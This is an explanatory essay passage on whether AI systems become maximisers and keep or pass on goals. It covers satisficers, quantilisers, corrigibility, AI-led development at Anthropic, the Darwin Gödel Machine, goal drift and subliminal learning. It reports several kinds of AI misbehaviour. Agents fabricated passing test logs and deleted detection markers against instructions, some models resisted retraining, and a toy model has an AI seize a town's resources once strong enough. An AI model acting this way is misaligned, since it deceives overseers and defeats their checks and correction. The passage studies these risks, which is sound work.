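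A system that selects actions by their predicted results need not maximise. It could be a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would often turn itself into a maximiser. On average, a maximiser gets at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, so becoming one is a simple way to reach the set level and may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

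In one commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected total of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine clips or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected total before the toss is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would choose ten, which would raise her expected total to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. This meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the show.

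Sally has to rewrite herself only because she decides one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the nine clips. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer that can commit like this already behaves like a maximiser. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target. If Sally's target were 8.5, both strategies would reach it and she would have no reason to rewrite herself.

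The argument also depends on what "enough" means. If Sally's utility counts clips only up to nine, then nine clips and ten are worth the same to her. Her expected utility is 8.5 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by becoming a clip maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent is still a maximiser, of a utility function with a ceiling. If Sally instead wants the best possible chance of getting at least nine clips, she should avoid becoming a clip maximiser. She would prefer 20 clips for certain to a 90% chance of a million, but a clip maximiser would choose the gamble.

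In practice, a satisficer might still build a maximiser as a helper, and the helper might carry on after the satisficer has what it wanted. A satisficer also has no particular reason to stay satisfied. When commenters suggested adding a rule that expected utility must never fall below the target, Armstrong pointed out that the machine could obey it by blinding itself so that it never received bad news. In one of several short posts from March 2015, listed under *Satisficer* on the same forum, he discusses satisficers' undefined behaviour. If fifty plans are all good enough, the definition does not determine which one the machine will choose.

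Some later designs aim at a target instead of a minimum. *Aspiration Based Non Maximizing AI Agent Designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. If the number is nine paperclips, a successor that makes a thousand is a failure, so Armstrong's reason for handing over to a maximiser no longer applies. The agent's preferences also can't be those of an expected-utility maximiser. Eight clips for certain would miss the target by one, and so would ten, but a coin toss between eight and ten has an expected value of exactly nine, so the agent prefers the coin toss to either certain result. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because the average of two utilities cannot be higher than both.

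### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is another alternative to the maximiser, and it comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, illustrates what can go wrong with an expected-utility maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a set of plans, each with a probability, such as the probability that a human trader would adopt it. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top plans that together make up, say, a tenth of the total probability, and picks one at random.

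Picking in this way makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it would be if the machine picked from the whole collection, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. Suppose one human plan in 100,000 would crash the market. The quantiliser chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximiser chooses it every time if it is the most profitable plan available.

The same limit applies to building a maximiser. If one human plan in a million involves building one, the quantiliser chooses such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per decision. MIRI also notes that maximising need not be a good way to quantilise. A satisficer can use a maximiser to reach its threshold, but a maximiser always takes the top plan, so it is a poor tool for choosing at random from the best tenth.

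This makes a quantiliser more stable than the first version of Sally, but over 100,000 independent decisions, the chance that at least one leads to a maximiser could still be as high as 63%. A maximiser that preserves its goal might never change back. The risk also depends on the collection of plans. Engineers often write programs to solve hard problems, and if one in twenty of their plans for some task involved building a maximiser, the quantiliser might choose such a plan half the time.

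Satisficers and quantilisers both rank plans by their predicted results, so they count as optimisers in the broad sense. Their stability is a reason to doubt that all AI systems will become *maximisers*, but it doesn't show that a design without prediction and scoring would last. Rule-based machines can also last, because nothing in them generates possible changes to their design. They stay the same until engineers replace them.

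### Is there also a pull towards particular goals?

Even if systems converged on being optimisers, that would not settle what their goals were. Flint imagines adding to his valley a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped the ball. But changing a single sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead, and it would be just as good an optimiser.

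Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, so some goals could still arise more often or last longer than others. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that value systems with a certain network structure are more likely to survive repeated self-modification aimed at greater intelligence. If he was right, self-improvement would eliminate some goals more often than others, even though every goal was possible at the start.

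Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that corrigible AIs, meaning AIs that help people to correct them, form a broad basin of attraction, so an AI that starts out roughly corrigible would tend to become more so. He reasoned that an AI that roughly wants what its overseers want will also want to find and fix its own mistakes about what they want, because the overseers would want it to.

Suppose we could measure how far an AI's goal is from what its overseers intend. Before each redesign, the overseers halve the distance if the AI cooperates. The redesign then adds 1 by accident. An AI that starts at 6 goes to 4, then 3, then 2.5, and settles near 2. Now suppose that an AI more than 10 away no longer values correction and resists it. One that starts at 12 goes to 13, then 14, and keeps drifting. Christiano hopes the boundary is far enough out that engineers can start inside it. The usual objection,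 which Yudkowsky has pressed, is that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, so an AI could be close to its overseers' wishes on every other subject and still be outside the boundary because it resists correction.

A corrigible AI can still be an optimiser, since it can predict results and score them by what its overseers want. But if its overseers decided they preferred a system without goals, it would help them build one. Corrigibility would therefore raise *b*, or at least leave it for people to choose.

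Mark Waser argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) quotes this claim in order to dispute it. Waser reasoned that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that if it ignores others for long, they will turn on it. He offered human beings as proof that this can happen. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked in 2010 what would follow if the AI were too powerful for others to threaten.

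Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this mathematically. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. Some regions may not matter to it. They prove that extracting resources from such a region never lowers the agent's utility if the extraction uses up no resources permanently and takes none that its plans for other regions need. Since extra resources can only widen its options, the agent will often have a positive reason to take them. People living in the region are safe only if the agent values the region's state for its own sake, and perhaps not even then. The agent will trade with them only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

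Suppose an AI can gain 100 units by trading with a town, or 300 units, minus whatever is lost in the fight, by seizing everything in it. If the fight would lose it 250 units, attacking would gain only 50, so the AI trades. If the AI becomes stronger and would lose only 100, attacking would gain 200, so it attacks. The AI's cooperation depends on the balance of power, which can shift as the AI improves.

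The model has a single planner that knows exactly what each action will do, so it fits a dominant AI much better than a society of rivals. Waser thinks that many diverse minds will eventually do better than one immense mind, so an AI would do better to be sociable even if nobody could threaten it. The model is no test of that claim. But Waser concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he wants designers to give AIs moral emotions that the AIs can't alter. Those emotions would have to keep the AI behaving morally until it reached the attractor.

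## Do current AI systems keep their goals and pass them on?

A goal may survive a series of redesigns because the AI protected it or because people put it back each time. The persistence argument depends on the AI protecting it. AI companies now use AI systems for much of the work of building new ones, so we can ask how close these systems have come to protecting their own goals.

### How much of AI development does AI do?

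The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Some of the other lines came from automatic generators, so people wrote less than a fifth.

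On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. According to the news site Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing reports that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September. But Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing, and warns that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore be partly due to a change in what Anthropic counted. Its leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

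The volume of code is an even rougher guide. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for the following quarter.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". On the scale it uses, AI at the second-highest level does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and at the highest level it works without them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude.

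To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore reporting on itself, using its own model as the grader. If the grader was equally generous in both months, both figures would be too high, but that could hardly explain the rise from 1% to 26%.

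Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Their main estimate, quoted by The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

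In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and we simply add up the causes, everything except AI would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

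In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, which is only about 1.85 times as fast. Human review of code has become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, and Gwern described the same limit for a trading system with a human supervisor.

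People still supervise the work, but machines now do much of the checking. Engineers direct Claude and review what it writes, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. A monitoring system checks the agents' actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

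### Who chooses what to aim for?

At Anthropic, people set the goal and increasingly leave the method to Claude. The company tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself. In every case, Anthropic chose speed as the goal and decided how to measure it before the test began.

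An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to having one AI oversee the training of another. Claude agents had to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared what they found. Their score was the fraction they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor got 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

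Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric that determined what counted as a good result.

Claude seems to be getting better at choosing intermediate steps. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127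 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

These are choices of subgoals. Claude can choose a better experiment, but the company still decides what the research is for. Unlike the optimiser in the persistence argument, Claude works on its successor because its developers assign it that work. These figures don't measure what it would build if it had the choice.

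The division of labour is also less secure than it sounds, because Anthropic uses Claude to generate and process training data and to run evaluations and safety audits. An error in Claude's values could affect both what the next model learns and the tests meant to catch the error. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors. METR finds that research currently advances mainly through AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the assessment found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

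### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the AI carries out more of the improvement process. The system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software around it: instructions, tools for running commands and editing files, and a procedure for tackling a problem. The agents rewrite only this software, and the language model stays the same.

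1. An archive starts with one simple agent.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and so do agents with few offspring.
3. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes an improvement to its software.
4. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
5. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark.
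6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The process then returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and compare them.

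The archive mattered a good deal. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, the SWE-bench score reached just 23%. Without the archive, a bad change damages the agent that has to make every later one, and the system can't return to an earlier design. The archive also keeps agents whose changes look unhelpful at first, and the line that led to the best agent included some that scored worse than their parents. In a third version, the agents that made the edits never improved, and the score reached 39%. Self-improvement therefore helped, because an agent better at coding is also better at editing agents.

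Some agents found ways to look successful. One was supposed to test its code with a separate tool, but instead wrote a log that made it look as if the tests had run and passed. This misled mainly the agent itself, which later took the log as proof that its code worked. The researchers then tried using the same evolutionary process to reduce such fabrications, adding markers to the logs to help a detector find them. One variant got a perfect score by deleting the markers, against explicit instructions, while the fabrication continued. The researchers caught this because the system keeps a record of every change.

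The loop favours whatever raises the score that the researchers chose, and deleting the markers raised it. The faked result would be hard to explain if the loop instead preserved a goal of writing honest, working software. If the researchers replaced SWE-bench with a test that rewarded the shortest programs, the same archive would begin to fill with agents that write short programs, and the existing agents would have no reason to resist the change.

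The paperclip AI compares its possible successors itself, but an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine only makes an edit, and the surrounding program ranks the results. Suppose two offspring both score 40%, and one has also acquired a strong preference for some programming language. The program ranks them equally, but an agent that wanted its successors to share its preferences would favour the one that did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can improve its own design over many rounds, but it provides no evidence that an AI would pass on a goal of its own.

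We could instead count the whole system, including its archive and benchmark, as the optimiser. Its goal stayed the same through all 80 rounds. But the agents could not change the selection rule, so this is little evidence about whether an AI that could change its own goal would keep it.

### Does an agent keep a goal through a long task?

An AI system can also drift from its goal during a single task, even if its design stays the same. Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They put agents built on four language models in charge of investments in a simulated stock market. Each agent received a goal in its opening instructions and then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. In some runs, it had to work towards a different goal for a while before returning to the first. The researchers measured how far its behaviour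 departed from what the original goal required.

An agent can drift from its goal by doing the wrong thing or by failing to do something it should. If its goal is to cut the emissions of the companies it owns, but it spent a period buying the most profitable shares, including oil companies, it has to both stop buying oil shares and sell the ones it holds.

All the models drifted to some extent. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with the agents' growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns of behaviour as the record of their work got longer. Suppose the depot tells the delivery robot to save its battery until noon and then to deliver as many parcels as it can. By noon the robot's log contains four hours of driving to save battery, and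 if the robot imitates that log, it will keep driving the same way all afternoon.

An agent that copies its past actions fails differently from Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which deliberately replaces its goal. The copying agent has not chosen a new goal, and it can still read its original instructions. In Drescher's terms, it has moved from being a choice machine towards being a situation-action machine, with its own history as the situation. This fits the earlier finding that a model can express consistent preferences in a questionnaire without reliably acting on them.

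The four models date from 2024, and developers have since trained their successors for much longer tasks. Newer agents may well drift less on tasks of the same length. But they also work for many more hours and hand parts of a job to other agents, so an agent that has drifted may pass the wrong goal to the next one. A new agent that gets the original instructions from a person starts without the drift.

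Drift happens when an agent does too little to keep its goal. Some models do act to protect their existing values from retraining, but in a 2025 comparison of 25 models by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, only five showed signs of this. The difference between models is hard to explain if intelligence alone leads to goal preservation. It suggests that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

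### A fondness for owls, passed on in numbers

Traits can pass from one model to another even if neither model's designers intend it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one copy of the language model GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a second copy, the student, which had no such instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

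The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no special liking for owls had no such effect. The method also worked with other animals, and with computer code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned by training it on insecure computer code, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student model trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to about 10% of a set of open-ended questions, and some of those answers endorsed violence. Students of ordinary teachers gave misaligned answers to less than 1% of the questions.

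Transmission requires the teacher and student to share a base model, or to have base models that started from the same parameters. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not transmit the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Putting the lists in a model's instructions, without training on them, did not transmit it either. Both results count against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden message about owls that any capable model could decode.

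Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the condition. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher did, one small enough step of training on the teacher's output, whatever the subject, will not move the student away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and the second controls how much it likes owls. The teacher's special training has moved its parameters to 1 and 2, while the student's are still 0. If the model answers a question about numbers by adding its two parameters, the teacher answers 3 and the student answers 0. Training the student to match the teacher raises both of its parameters equally, say by 0.3, because both contribute equally to the answer. The student now likes owls slightly more, even though it was trained only on a question about numbers.

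In a different base model, the parameter in the second position might have nothing to do with owls. Training would still bring the student's answers about numbers closer to the teacher's, but it would not tend to change the student's taste in animals.

One premise of the persistence argument is that a successor can really have its predecessor's goal. For some traits, this is easier to achieve than the difficulty of proving or inspecting a successor's goals would suggest. In these experiments, models passed on a trait without the understanding that Salib thought an AI would need. But the trait passed only partially, and a liking for owls is very different from a goal that guides plans. If each generation kept 60% of a trait, less than 8% would remain after five generations.

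This kind of inheritance needs no optimiser. The teacher had no goal of passing anything on, and the same process can transmit a defect as easily as a goal. A company that trains each new model partly on the output of the last could therefore pass on an unwanted trait even if its filters find nothing wrong with the data. Starting the new model from a fresh base would prevent this kind of transmission, though a student can still learn values from text that openly expresses them.
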